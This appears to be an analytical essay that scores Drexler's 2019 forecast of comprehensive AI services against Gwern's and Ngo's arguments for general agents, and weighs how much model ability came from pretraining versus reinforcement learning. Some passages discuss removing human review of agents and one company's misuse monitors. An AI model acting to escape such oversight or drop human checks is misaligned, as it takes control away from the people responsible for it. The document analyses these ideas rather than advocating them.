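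General language models don't meet Drexler's first condition, because their training text covers almost every subject. For GPT-2, translation itself was a surplus ability, since OpenAI had tried to keep other languages out of its training text. By 2024 general models were among the best systems in the field's main annual translation contest, whose organizers subtitled their report "The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet". (LLM stands for large language model and MT for machine translation.)

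The vehicle path example got a more direct test in October 2024, when the self-driving car company Waymo published a research model called EMMA. Waymo built it on Gemini, Google's general model, which can translate. EMMA takes camera images and text, such as an instruction to turn left, and writes out the car's planned path as a list of coordinates. It set a record on one standard motion planning test. Waymo found that training EMMA jointly on planning, detecting objects and mapping the road improved its results on all three, as one would expect if the tasks rely on some of the same computations.

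EMMA doesn't quite refute Drexler's sentence. Waymo had to train Gemini further on driving data before it could plan paths for cars, so Gemini did not learn this by translating. Drexler also wrote about an *efficient* translation system, and Waymo acknowledged that EMMA required a lot of computation, could handle only a few image frames at a time and did not use lidar or radar. A car has little computing power to spare for a large model. In December 2025 Waymo described how it trains smaller models, for use on the road, to imitate its large ones.

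The claim about surplus abilities was therefore partly right. Drexler's reasoning was sound for a system with a narrow task and a strong reason to limit capacity, but he mistakenly treated those conditions as the norm. He also assumed that each extra ability requires substantial resources of its own. That assumption fails when abilities share machinery, because removing one of them may save almost nothing.

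### One objective for many tasks

In the London talk, Drexler said of training a system on everything in the world under a single objective, "I don't think that's a coherent idea." He asked what reward could teach a system organic chemistry, ancient Greek and the control of tennis-playing robots.

In the report, Drexler argued that the best way to get broad ability was to combine narrow components. Organic chemistry and financial management have little to do with each other, so different people can learn them at the same time, and he expected the same of machines. Systems that learn from rewards had trouble transferring skills even between similar games. He also thought it would be surprising if the same network design were best for playing Go, recognizing faces and translating French.

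He pictured all possible tasks as a tiled space where similar tasks are close together. Each tile is a service, and a program sends each request to the service that fits it best. If a request falls into a gap between tiles, a development service makes a new tile, perhaps by fine-tuning a neighboring one.

OpenAI's researchers had an answer to the question about rewards within months of the talk. Next-token prediction is a single objective that covers both organic chemistry and ancient Greek, because both appear in text. It is much less obvious how to learn tennis from text, so Drexler's objection is still stronger for robots than for language.

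Some evidence favored joint training before 2019. In *One Model To Learn Them All* (2017), Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues trained one network on translation, speech recognition, image recognition and other tasks. Performance improved considerably on tasks with little data and fell slightly or not at all on tasks with plenty. Drexler cited the paper as an example of a mixture of experts, a design in which one component sends each piece of the input to a few of many small networks.

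This design was his most striking evidence that systems divide labor. In a 2017 Google translation system, the experts came to specialize in different aspects of the text without anyone assigning them roles. Many of the largest language models now use the same design, but their developers train all the experts together on one objective, and the experts do not correspond to services that a customer could ask for. When Mistral AI examined its Mixtral model in 2024, it found no obvious pattern in which experts handled which topics. The specialization had more to do with syntax.

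Drexler was right that narrow training can leave out relevant examples. A driving system may rarely see a child chase a ball into the road, although children often chase balls on playgrounds. He proposed giving the driving system access to a separate component that models human behavior. Waymo instead started from a model that had already learned about people and much else.

Drexler's expectation that broad ability would best be built from narrow components proved wrong for language. By 2023, the systems with the widest range of language skills were single models such as GPT-4, not combinations of specialized components such as translators and summarizers. His expectation was reasonable at the time, since the best results in early 2019 still came from separate copies of a model, each fine-tuned for one task.

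### Where the complexity went

Drexler also argued that putting general abilities into a single agent would make AI more complicated. The agent would need all the abilities of a full set of services and a way to coordinate them. Its developers would also have to find one goal that led it to do every useful task and nothing harmful. In his view, descriptions of such agents hid this complexity and offered "only the illusion of simplicity".

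Drexler's argument was wrong about how hard it would be to build a general system for language tasks. GPT-3 was still complex, and nobody designed its parameters one by one or knows what most of them do. But training put its abilities together, so the engineers didn't have to. Thousands of separate services would have needed thousands of sets of examples and a program to coordinate them, while OpenAI needed one large collection of text and one objective.

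However, his full claim was narrower and concerned an autonomous agent that rewrites itself and has a single overarching goal. GPT-4 is nothing like such an agent, so that part of his claim has not been tested.

### Drexler's own review

Drexler revisited the report in 2023, a few months after GPT-4 came out. He wrote that language models had "diverged far from anything I'd anticipated", but that his abstract model of how AI would develop and be organized fit reality quite well. He had imagined specialized systems providing specialized services, but a single general technology could translate, summarize, hold a conversation, answer medical questions and write code.

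His largest concession was that language models showed how one system could have many functions, which he said undercut his argument about complexity significantly but not decisively. They also suggested that general agents might be easier to develop than he had thought. He now expected people to build them, though he still knew of no persuasive argument that they were more valuable or safer than a set of focused ones. He found some of this far from reassuring, since a model with no goals of its own can play an agent with dangerous ones if prompted to. He also thought language models had made the risks he listed in 2019 more concrete and urgent.

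Drexler thought most of his report had held up. Models had gained broad knowledge that people could direct to particular tasks, and fine-tuning and prompts kept them focused in a way he called "flawed, but bounded". As he had predicted, they had learned from text what people approve and disapprove of. They had learned a great deal about the world without acting in it, which eased his worry about training agents by trial and error in realistic environments. Developers were using models to write training data and give feedback for other models, which fit his view that AI would speed up its own development without any system rewriting itself. A few of his arguments concerned situations that had not yet arisen, such as very fast self-reinforcing progress in basic research.

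He granted that one model could have many abilities rather than being a narrow component, but pointed out that people were combining language models with tools and other kinds of model. His picture of tiles described a rather flat organization, but he thought more stable patterns of delegation were closer to what was happening. He expected the best general-purpose language systems to use several models even for tasks that involve only language.

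He said less about surplus abilities. He noted that developers were under pressure to make language models smaller and cheaper, and that current uses were consistent with his claim that people can often infer the limits of an opaque system's abilities. The second point was too favorable to the report, since GPT-2's ability in French had surprised even its developers.

Drexler summed up the lesson as "Generality facilitates specialization". A developer who wants a specialized system can start from a general model and adapt it with prompts, fine-tuning or further training. Google made Minerva from PaLM this way, and Waymo made EMMA from Gemini. The translation company Unbabel built Tower, one of the strongest systems in the 2024 translation contest, by training a general open model further on multilingual text.

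This principle explains the record well, but it reverses the order in the 2019 report, where narrow systems come first and are then combined to achieve breadth. Drexler described one kind of general starting point, a compact "learning kernel" that could produce systems for translation, vision and spacecraft design. But he expected developers who optimized it for compactness to remove almost all its information about the world, including history, geography and vocabulary, so each new system would learn its own field from fresh data. A pretrained language model is useful as a starting point largely because it already contains that information.

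The abstract model's survival is also weak evidence for it. When GPT-4 translates a letter, it provides a translation service, and that would be true no matter how OpenAI had built it.

### What readers remembered

Some readers inferred claims that Drexler's report did not make. In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023), Matthew Barnett still agreed with many parts of the report but thought it had neglected foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and adapt to many tasks. The report had given Barnett the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for every task in the economy, though Barnett acknowledged that Drexler might not have intended this.

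Drexler suggested fine-tuning existing networks for similar tasks and reusing components across many services. He also expected a module for translating chemistry textbooks to benefit from models trained on mathematics, and he thought the boundaries between areas of expertise should be soft.

A commenter on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* objected instead that AI seemed to be heading toward one huge system rather than millions of separate ones, and that GPT-4 was already more unified than Drexler's writing had led people to expect. This criticism matches Drexler's text more closely, since he had written that it was "difficult to imagine" what generalization by a single system could mean across the whole range of human knowledge.

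## Did AI develop as bounded services or as general agents?

A model can have general abilities without being an agent. GPT-4 could translate, write code and answer medical questions, but in its original form it replied to a request and then stopped. Drexler was wrong to expect broad language ability to come from narrow components, but he could still have been right that people would rely on bounded services and have little practical reason to want a general agent.

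### Drexler's case against general agents

Drexler titled one section of his 2019 report "AGI agents offer no compelling value". He argued that people value AI for what it does, such as driving a car, caring for a patient or proving a theorem. No single job needs every ability, so a company that can order new services as needed gains little from a system that can do everything. Separate services also let engineers test a component once and reuse it, and set competing systems to check each other's work.

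The claim is narrower than the title suggests, because Drexler was writing about agents that modify themselves and pursue their own goals. He called general agents that provide services "surely useful" and counted them as part of CAIS. He thought people would probably build AGI anyway "unless actively prevented", because so many wanted to. He also saw no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents.

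The claim is very hard to refute as a whole because almost any useful system counts as a service, but its implication for demand can be checked. If general agents added little, customers with a choice would mostly keep using systems that answer one request at a time.

### Why Gwern expected agents to win

Gwern had already argued the opposite in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016. A tool AI works out what to do and leaves the doing to a person, as when Google Maps suggests routes and the driver picks one. An agent AI carries out the action itself. Gwern thought agents would win out over tools because people want to be at their destination rather than get good advice about how to drive there.

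The economic part of the argument is about delay. Suppose an AI system takes 50 minutes to write a program and a person takes 10 minutes to check it. As the system gets faster, the person's check takes up a larger share of the total time.

| AI's time | Person's time | Total | Time saved by dropping the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes | 10 minutes | 60 minutes | 17% |
| 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 15 minutes | 67% |
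| 30 seconds | 10 minutes | 10.5 minutes | 95% |

Gwern's example was high-frequency trading. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, faster software can at most double the speed of the process. The overseer may also stop improving the decisions. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as teams, the humans at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

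Gwern also argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to study, how long to compute and when to consult a database should learn more than one that can't make these choices. An agent can also decline to act, so in principle it can always do at least as well as a tool.

That last step compares only abilities. Someone who buys advice from a system that can't place orders may be paying for exactly that limit. Gwern accepted that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the adoption of agents, and that they would be harder to build and could need much more computation to train. The argument about intelligence also fared badly at first, since GPT-3 and GPT-4 acquired most of their breadth from a fixed collection of text. (Gwern has kept adding to the essay. A remark about how well GPT-3 could imitate agents can't be part of the 2016 forecast.)

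Gwern later listed Drexler's report as arguing that narrow tools would win out economically. This is a little unfair, since Drexler's services included agents such as self-driving cars.

### Ngo's objections

Richard Ngo discussed CAIS with Drexler several times before publishing *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* in January 2019. He agreed that services would probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system, but disagreed about what would happen after that. He thought powerful services would be hard to make safe one by one, and weak ones would be hard to combine into something that could compete with a unified agent.

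One reason was that many tasks don't divide neatly into separate services. To write his response to Drexler, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he wrote. He found it hard to see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the response. Ngo accepted that an advanced system might have modules, but he expected training to produce better divisions than engineers could specify.

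Ngo also pointed out that people use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. If services needed similar faculties, merging them would be more efficient, especially if the merged system could learn new tasks quickly without retraining. GPT-3 came close to this sixteen months later, and Ngo's argument held up better than anything in Drexler's report on the same question.

Another objection, similar to Gwern's, was that a company would have no reason to keep a chief executive who could no longer improve on one AI system's strategy or another's execution of it. The owners might then link the systems and give them an unlimited goal such as maximizing shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

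### Paying for generality once

In 2023 Matthew Barnett explained in economic terms why general models had prevailed over separate models for each task. Training a new model for each task makes sense when training is cheap, as it mostly was in 2018, but is very wasteful when adequate performance takes around 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

Barnett compares two imaginary worlds. In one, automating each task costs $1 trillion. In the other, a general model costs $999 billion, and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion.

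| Tasks automated | Separate models | One general model, adapted | Cost per task with the general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion | $100.9 billion |
| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.099 trillion | $11 billion |

For a single task there is no difference. For a hundred, the general model is about 91 times cheaper.

The effect on speed is even larger. Suppose developers spend $100 billion a year and automate the first task after ten years, whether they build separate models or a general one. With separate models, each further task takes another ten years, so they reach the hundredth after a thousand years. With a general model, they reach the hundredth about a year after the first. Barnett therefore expected a sudden burst of automation instead of a slow advance from the most profitable tasks to the least.

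These costs also limit the number of suppliers. A newcomer must spend $1 trillion to compete for even one task, while a company that already owns a general model spends $1 billion. If three companies each built a general model and divided the hundred tasks among themselves, they would spend a total of $3.1 trillion, almost three times what one company would. Barnett concluded that only a few firms could supply the best general models, though many others could sell adapted versions.

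The numbers are invented, and Barnett qualified the conclusions drawn from them. Generality comes in degrees, so the burst could be spread over several generations of models. Barnett guessed that going from a model that could automate a few valuable tasks to one that could automate almost everything would take between 100,000 and 10 billion times more training compute. Barnett also expected some specialization to survive, because large general models cost more to run. For example, a company might want an AI chief executive to be as general as possible but prefer a cheaper, specialized model for translation.

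The conclusion about suppliers also depends on nobody giving a general model away. Developers have released the parameters of many models, and by mid-2026 some of these were not far behind the best commercial ones. A company that starts from a released model pays only to adapt it.

Adaptation can be expensive too. In May 2026 OpenAI set up a consulting company with more than $4 billion in backing, according to Intel Capital's *B(I)ack to the (AI) Future*, and Anthropic set up one to help medium-sized businesses adopt its Claude models. These sums are much less than the cost of training a separate model for every client, but they suggest that the last step, fitting a model into an organization, takes more work than the illustration implies. Barnett's forecast about shared costs held, but the sudden burst has only partly happened.

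### Is a million copies one system?

Barnett credited Drexler with correctly predicting millions of AIs instead of one huge system that acts as a unified entity. The commenter who saw AI heading toward one huge system disagreed, writing that everyone had expected AI systems to be copied, including people who feared a single superintelligence. The commenter argued that all the copies of GPT-4 had the same training, the same memories and roughly the same values, with no factions or separate modules. By this reasoning, there were only a handful of AIs in the sense that mattered, made by about three companies.

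Barnett replied that copies of GPT-4 did not act together, plan jointly or pursue long-term goals, and that their values depended partly on the prompt. In his view, GPT-4 was "just a bounded service", as Drexler had described. He said that GPT-4 was not very modular but the economy built on it could be, since people are also general and still divide up their work.

The two were counting different things. A single set of parameters was used in millions of separate conversations, each with its own instructions and no access to the others.

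Barnett conceded too much when he called having identical copies a significant point against Drexler. Drexler had predicted that centralized learning would dominate, with many agents pooling their experience and running the same software. A thousand self-driving cars, for example, can collect a year's worth of driving in less than nine hours, and each car bears only a thousandth of the training cost. He missed that copies of one model could share that cost across completely different jobs.

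Market concentration is also poor evidence against Drexler. Another commenter remembered him saying he could easily imagine the whole collection of services on one floor of DeepMind's building.

Barnett and the first commenter named some observations that would support one side or the other, and the commenter suggested checking again in two years. The table also shows how things stood in late 2026.

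| Observation | Would support | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Millions of different fine-tuned versions of the largest models, owned by different companies | Many systems | Companies build many custom agents, often on the same few models |
| Products that act instead of only answering | One system | Clearly happened |
| Copies that coordinate to achieve long-term goals | One system | Copies coordinate on projects, but people assign the projects |
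| Copies with different memories or values | Many systems | Agents keep separate notes for each project; their training is still shared |

### The end of 2023

At the end of 2023, Drexler's forecast of bounded services seemed more accurate than forecasts of general agents. The most popular AI product was a chatbot that answered bounded requests. People had also tried to build agents. Within weeks of getting access to GPT-3 in 2020, someone had connected it to a command line to see if it could work by itself. In 2023, programs such as Auto-GPT gave GPT-4 a goal and had it choose its own next steps, but they often got stuck. Drexler wrote that year that the world so far seemed to be one of AI services.

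The agents then available didn't work well enough to show whether people wanted agents. Even rare mistakes add up over a long task, a problem janus had described for single tokens. A small improvement in reliability, or a good way of checking for mistakes, can therefore make an agent useful enough to be a product.

### From answering to acting

Agents first began checking models' work in programming. A chatbot writes code and leaves the user to test it. Stratechery's *Agents Over Bubbles* describes how, with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, the user instructs an agent, which has a model write the code, tests it and tries again if it fails. The agent can do this without the user, much as Gwern had expected.

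Codex came out in April 2025 as a tool for software developers. By June 2026 it had more than 5 million weekly users, over six times as many as in February, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). About a fifth were office workers who weren't developers, and they mostly used it to produce reports, spreadsheets, presentations and contracts. This group was growing more than three times as fast as the developers.

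*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analyzed how people used Codex. The share of individual users who had asked for at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours had risen almost tenfold since the start of the year. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents simultaneously at some point each week.

Agents had largely replaced ChatGPT for work inside OpenAI, which said that 98% of its employees used its Codex agents (Constantin, 2026). The median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much text with the company's tools in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median researcher generated more than 50 times as much.

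OpenAI's staff are not typical customers, and Johnston and colleagues found that adoption elsewhere was lower and less even. The amount of text is also a poor measure of value, since an agent that keeps failing can produce a lot of it. But the switch away from ChatGPT is good evidence about demand, because these employees could use either product as much as they liked and chose the agent for most work.

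The forecast that people would have little use for general agents therefore failed, at least for work on a computer. Drexler's stricter claim, about agents that rewrite themselves and pursue their own goals, has not been tested, because nobody sells such agents. Gwern's economic forecast held for programming, where software can do much of the checking. It is less clear whether it held for work such as legal advice, where mistakes are harder to detect and someone has to take responsibility for them.

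### Teams, smaller models and routing

Agents also began to divide work among themselves. In February 2026 Anthropic added teams of agents to Claude Code. Osmani (2026) explains in *Claude Code Swarms* that a lead agent can give parts of a job to several others, which research, debug and build in parallel and report to one another. Each can have a specialized role.

A Claude Code team resembles Drexler's collection of services, with one service coordinating the rest. But Drexler pictured developers training a system for each role, while the members of a Claude Code team can all be copies of one general model with different instructions. Among Codex users, 26.6% used "skills", which are shareable instructions for complex workflows. Users can specialize an agent this way by writing a page of text, and can give it another role an hour later.

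Businesses do something similar on a larger scale. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* recounts that the Japanese internet company Rakuten began using Claude in March 2025 to speed up programming, and later built custom agents for teams across the company. Employees on those teams may see a specialized service where the engineers see one model with many sets of instructions.

Prices are one way to check Barnett's prediction that running costs would preserve some specialization. A 2026 developer guide from Noqta lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. The small Haiku 4.5 model costs $1 and $5. The guide recommends keeping Fable for difficult work, such as large code migrations, and sending frequent, simple requests to cheaper models. If each request had the same amount of text, a company that sent nine out of ten to Haiku would pay 19%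 of the cost of using Fable for everything.

There is strong pressure to use smaller models, but a smaller model isn't necessarily narrower. Haiku also translates, summarizes and writes code, though less well than larger models. Barnett was right that cost would create a range of models, but the cheaper ones are more general than the example of a dedicated translator suggests.

Anthropic also routes some requests to a different model for safety. Separate AI systems check for possible misuse of Fable 5 in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When they flag a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers it, according to Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork*. The user gets a notice, and the rest of the conversation stays with Opus.

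This arrangement supports both readings. The misuse detectors are narrow components that check a more powerful system from outside, which is one of the main benefits Drexler claimed for services. But a flagged biology question goes to a second general model rather than to a biology service.

### Services that behave like agents

The main argument for describing the AI systems of 2026 as services is that a person or company assigns their work, pays for it and can stop it. In Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams*, for example, people set the strategy and Claude carries it out. Development also remains separate from use, as Drexler expected, because a model's parameters normally stay fixed while it works.

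The case for calling these systems general agents is that the same system can work on a legal document, a data analysis or a broken program, and it chooses its own steps and tools. Noqta describes sessions that last several days, in which the agent keeps notes in files so it can continue where it left off. As the jobs get longer, the person who assigned them makes fewer of the decisions.

Both descriptions are accurate, which makes the dispute hard to score. Ngo warned in 2019 that "service" was a fuzzy idea that might stop making sense for much more powerful systems. Codex supports this concern. It is a service by Drexler's definition because it does a task for a customer, but it is also an agent by almost any definition.

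Drexler's framework still helps describe the limits on these systems, such as fixed tasks, outside checks and human approval. It was a poor guide to what customers would want within those limits. They wanted one system that could do many kinds of work with little supervision, and companies were soon competing to sell such systems.

Ngo's example of the redundant chief executive would be a better test of the remaining disagreement. A company would have to give a group of agents a permanent, open-ended goal, such as increasing its profits, and then stop reviewing their decisions. The agents in the usage figures mostly do shorter tasks, such as fixing a program or drafting a contract, and return the result to the person who asked for it.

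## How much of the generality came from predicting text?

By 2023 the language models that most people used had training beyond next-token prediction. OpenAI had used human rankings of answers to train ChatGPT, and GPT-4 could take images as input. Most of the forecasts were about predicting text, so scoring them fairly requires knowing which results came from text prediction and which came from these additions.

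The most useful experiments change one part of training and keep the rest the same. They suggest that pretraining supplied most of the knowledge and much of the reasoning ability of the models of 2022 and 2023. Reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check accounts for much more of the mathematical ability of the models of 2025 and 2026.

### Usefulness and ability

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on people's demonstrations and rankings, much as the company later did for ChatGPT. People who compared the models' answers preferred those from a 1.3-billion-parameter version of the fine-tuned model, called InstructGPT, to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

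People preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time when both models had 175 billion parameters and differed only in fine-tuning. They preferred it 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. Many of the test prompts came from customers who were already using an early InstructGPT, so they read like requests. A base model given the prompt "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career" may continue with more requests of the same kind.

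These comparisons measure usefulness, or how well an answer gives people what they asked for. A model's usefulness can be very different from its ability, which is whether it can do a task at all once the request is clear. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) reports how often models of several sizes removed offensive words from a sentence when told what was wrong with it.

| Model | About 1.3 billion parameters | 175 billion parameters |
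|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.1% | 38.5% |
| InstructGPT | 2.5% | 35.6% |

Model size greatly affected performance on this task, while fine-tuning had almost no effect. An InstructGPT model the same size as the one whose outputs people had preferred to GPT-3's nearly always failed.

OpenAI made a more direct comparison for GPT-4 by giving the multiple-choice parts of its exams to both the base model and the post-trained model, with solved examples in the prompt to show the base model what to do. The base model averaged 73.7% and the post-trained model 74.0%. The post-trained model scored ten points higher on the quantitative part of the GRE, a graduate admissions test, and 13 points lower on Advanced Placement microeconomics, but each difference was only four questions.

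OpenAI did not compare the two models on essays, because a model trained to follow instructions has an advantage there. The bar exam includes essays, so GPT-4's score on it is weaker evidence about pretraining. Its MMLU and HumanEval scores are better evidence, because both came from the base model. Apart from any contribution from images, those results count fully in favor of people who expected next-token prediction to lead to broad knowledge and basic programming.

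Post-training affected how well models performed tasks as well as how polite they were. When a task required using only the information in a given text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Its scores on reading comprehension and French-to-English translation fell at first, but Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary text prediction back into the training.

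### Writing out the steps

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) changed only the examples in the prompt, keeping the model's parameters and the test questions the same. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. An ordinary few-shot prompt gives only the answer, 11. Theirs also includes the steps: two cans of three make six balls, and five plus six is 11. With eight examples like this, PaLM's score on GSM-8K, a set of grade-school math problems, rose from 17.9% to 56.9%.

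A model's output becomes part of the text it predicts from. For example, once it has written that the cans in a word problem hold six balls, it can use that number in the next step instead of solving the whole problem at once.

Wei and colleagues also tested two other explanations for the benefit. One was that longer answers give a model more computation, so they had it write a row of dots before answering, but it did no better than with an ordinary prompt. The other was that the examples might have reminded the model of relevant knowledge. When they put the reasoning after the answer, the benefit disappeared again, so the model needed to write the steps first and then use them to answer.

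Writing out the steps helped large models with long problems. PaLM's score rose from 42.2% to 94.7% on a set of problems that took several steps, but it scored 94.1% with or without the method on problems that took one step. A version of PaLM with 8 billion parameters did slightly worse on GSM-8K when it wrote out its steps, because small models tended to write steps that were fluent but made no sense.

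In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) left out the examples and added "Let's think step by step" after each question. This raised the score of a post-trained version of GPT-3 on the multi-step problems from 17.7% to 78.7%, and PaLM's from 25.5% to 66.1%. The GPT-3 version scored 18.8% with "Don't think. Just feel." and 15.5% with "Abrakadabra!" The step-by-step prompt did not improve results on common-sense questions.

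A five-word prompt can't teach a model arithmetic, so the model must already have had the ability. PaLM is better evidence that the ability came from pretraining, because the GPT-3 version had also been trained on human feedback. These gains therefore came mostly from text prediction. The results also show that early testers of GPT-3 could easily have underestimated the model if they demanded an immediate answer.

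### Code, images and tools

The next table gives one comparison for each of the other ingredients. For the code comparison, Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues at the company Cohere trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters with and without code in 2024. OpenAI reported the image scores, which are for GPT-4, and Wei and colleagues reported the calculator scores, which are for PaLM.

| Ingredient | What changed | What stayed the same | How scores moved |
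|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Whether the pretraining text included programs | Model size | Up to 8.2% better (in relative terms) at reasoning in ordinary language; about 12 times better at programming |
| Images | Whether the prompt showed the exam's pictures | The exam questions | GRE quantitative: 157 to 163 out of 170; AMC 10, a school mathematics contest: 36 to 30 out of 150 |
| Calculator | Whether a program redid the sums in the written steps | The model and its prompt | GSM-8K: 56.9% to 58.6% |

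Code is text, and models learn it by next-token prediction. Its contribution to their generality therefore supports forecasts that this method would work, but not forecasts that training on ordinary prose would be enough.

One popular comparison is misleading as evidence for the importance of code, because both models had trained on code. With worked steps in the prompt, OpenAI's 2022 programming model Codex (not the later agent of the same name) scored 63.1% on GSM-8K, compared with 46.9% for a version of GPT-3 that followed instructions. OpenAI later listed that version as a fine-tuned copy of the same Codex model, so this is another comparison between a base model and a post-trained model, and here the base model did better.

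GPT-4 scored about the same on most exams with or without images. This shows that the exams could mostly be done without them, but not whether training on images improved GPT-4's performance on text. Testing that would require training two models on the same text, one with images and one without. Until someone does this at GPT-4's scale, its successes are slightly weaker evidence of what a model can learn from text alone.

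The calculator added less than two points to PaLM's score because most of the model's remaining mistakes were not in arithmetic. It helped UL2, a model with 20 billion parameters, much more, raising its score on a collection of easier problems from 19.1% to 42.7%. Tools help more when a model can decide what to compute, as with the version of GPT-4 that ran its own programs on MATH. The model's ability to write those programs still came largely from pretraining, but the exact results came from running them rather than from predicting text.

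### Rewarding correct answers

OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, and R1, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, relied heavily on a different kind of post-training. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program checks whether each final answer is right or whether the code passes its tests. Training then makes the successful solutions more likely and the others less likely, without anyone having to rank them. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), later systems also use other signals, including whether a proof is valid.

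DeepSeek trained one version, R1-Zero, by applying this method directly to a base model without first training it on human-written solutions, which makes the before-and-after comparison unusually clean. The model's single-attempt score on the 2024 AIME, a high-school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. By contrast, older post-training methods had changed GPT-4's average exam score by 0.3 points.

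Reinforcement learning might not deserve most of the credit for contest mathematics, despite that gain. The base model already solved some of the problems, so the training might only have made it do reliably what it could do occasionally. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the reasoning habits of DeepSeek's model as arising spontaneously from the training, but researchers found that some other base models already checked and reconsidered their work before any such training.

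### Counting success over many attempts

Researchers study this question with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem on a fraction p of its attempts, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

In a hypothetical test with two problems, the base model solves the first on 10% of its attempts and the second on 1%. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first on 80% but never solves the second.

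| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 40% |
| 10 | 37% | 50% |
| 256 | 96% | 50% |

The trained model is far better for anyone who wants one answer. With 256 attempts, though, the base model solves more of the test.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. This held in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead after 128 attempts. On a difficult contest, the base model could solve almost all the problems that the trained model could.

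With so many attempts, a model could reach some right answers by guessing, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. On GSM-8K, the base model had reached the right answer to 25 very hard problems, and for 24 of them at least one attempt was properly reasoned. Guessing is even less likely to explain success in programming, where code has to pass a set of tests.

They concluded that current methods make a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but do not give it new ways of reasoning. Training a smaller model on solutions written by a stronger one did extend what the smaller model could solve. They left open whether much longer training, or practice in acting over many steps, would change the result.

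### Can the training go beyond the base model?

Part of the decline in pass@256 comes from continuing to train on problems the model can already solve. In a typical run, the model tries each problem eight times. If it succeeds once, its success rate is probably around one in eight, and the chance of failing 256 times in a row is then about 10⁻¹⁵. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. Over the last 15 of 20 passes through the training problems, the score on one attempt rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the score on 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

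The total can therefore fall even when a model learns to solve new problems. Chen and colleagues found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during ordinary training, although more problems went from solvable to unsolved. When they trained only on problems with no successes so far, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports similar losses and gains for a standard method, which lost 6.3% of the problems the base model could solve and gained 5.4% that it couldn't. A modified method lost 2.8% and gained 6.3%.

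These gains are real but small, and a model that fails a problem 256 times might still solve it on the 300th attempt. Experiments with artificial tasks are more informative because researchers control everything the model has seen. In one design, a model learns two operations, f and g, but never sees them combined as f(g(x)). According to *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026), Yuan and colleagues found in 2025 that reinforcement learning could then teach the combination. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports the opposite for chains of algebra problems. Reinforcement learning did not teach a model that had mastered the separate steps to chain them until its earlier training included some two-part examples. With those examples, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts.

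Qu reconciles the two results by asking how often the base model happens to produce a complete solution. If it never does, every attempt gets the same failing score and the training has nothing to reinforce, even if the model can do each step perfectly. In Qu's experiments with three small models, a modest number of worked examples that combined the steps was enough for the training to start working.

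The benefit of reinforcement learning also depends on pretraining. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning helped most when pretraining had included a few fairly hard problems. It then raised pass@128 by more than 22 points on problems with 15 to 20 operations, about twice as long as the hard ones from pretraining. It added little when pretraining had already covered such problems well.

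The order of training may also matter. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that applying reinforcement learning directly to an unfinished base model increased the range of GSM-8K problems it could solve. When the same model was first fine-tuned on written solutions, reinforcement learning mostly made it more consistent.

Studies of the models' internals have not settled the question. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were inactive early in RLVR training and active by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that the training changed what models wrote but not how they internally represented errors in arithmetic. Both findings can be true because they concern different parts of a model's activity.

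The dispute is partly about what counts as new. As janus's arithmetic for single tokens showed, a model that becomes more reliable at each step can go from almost never finishing a long solution to finishing it often, without learning any new step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts this as a new ability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty of deciding what is new, since even a program that picked tokens at random would eventually write a correct solution.

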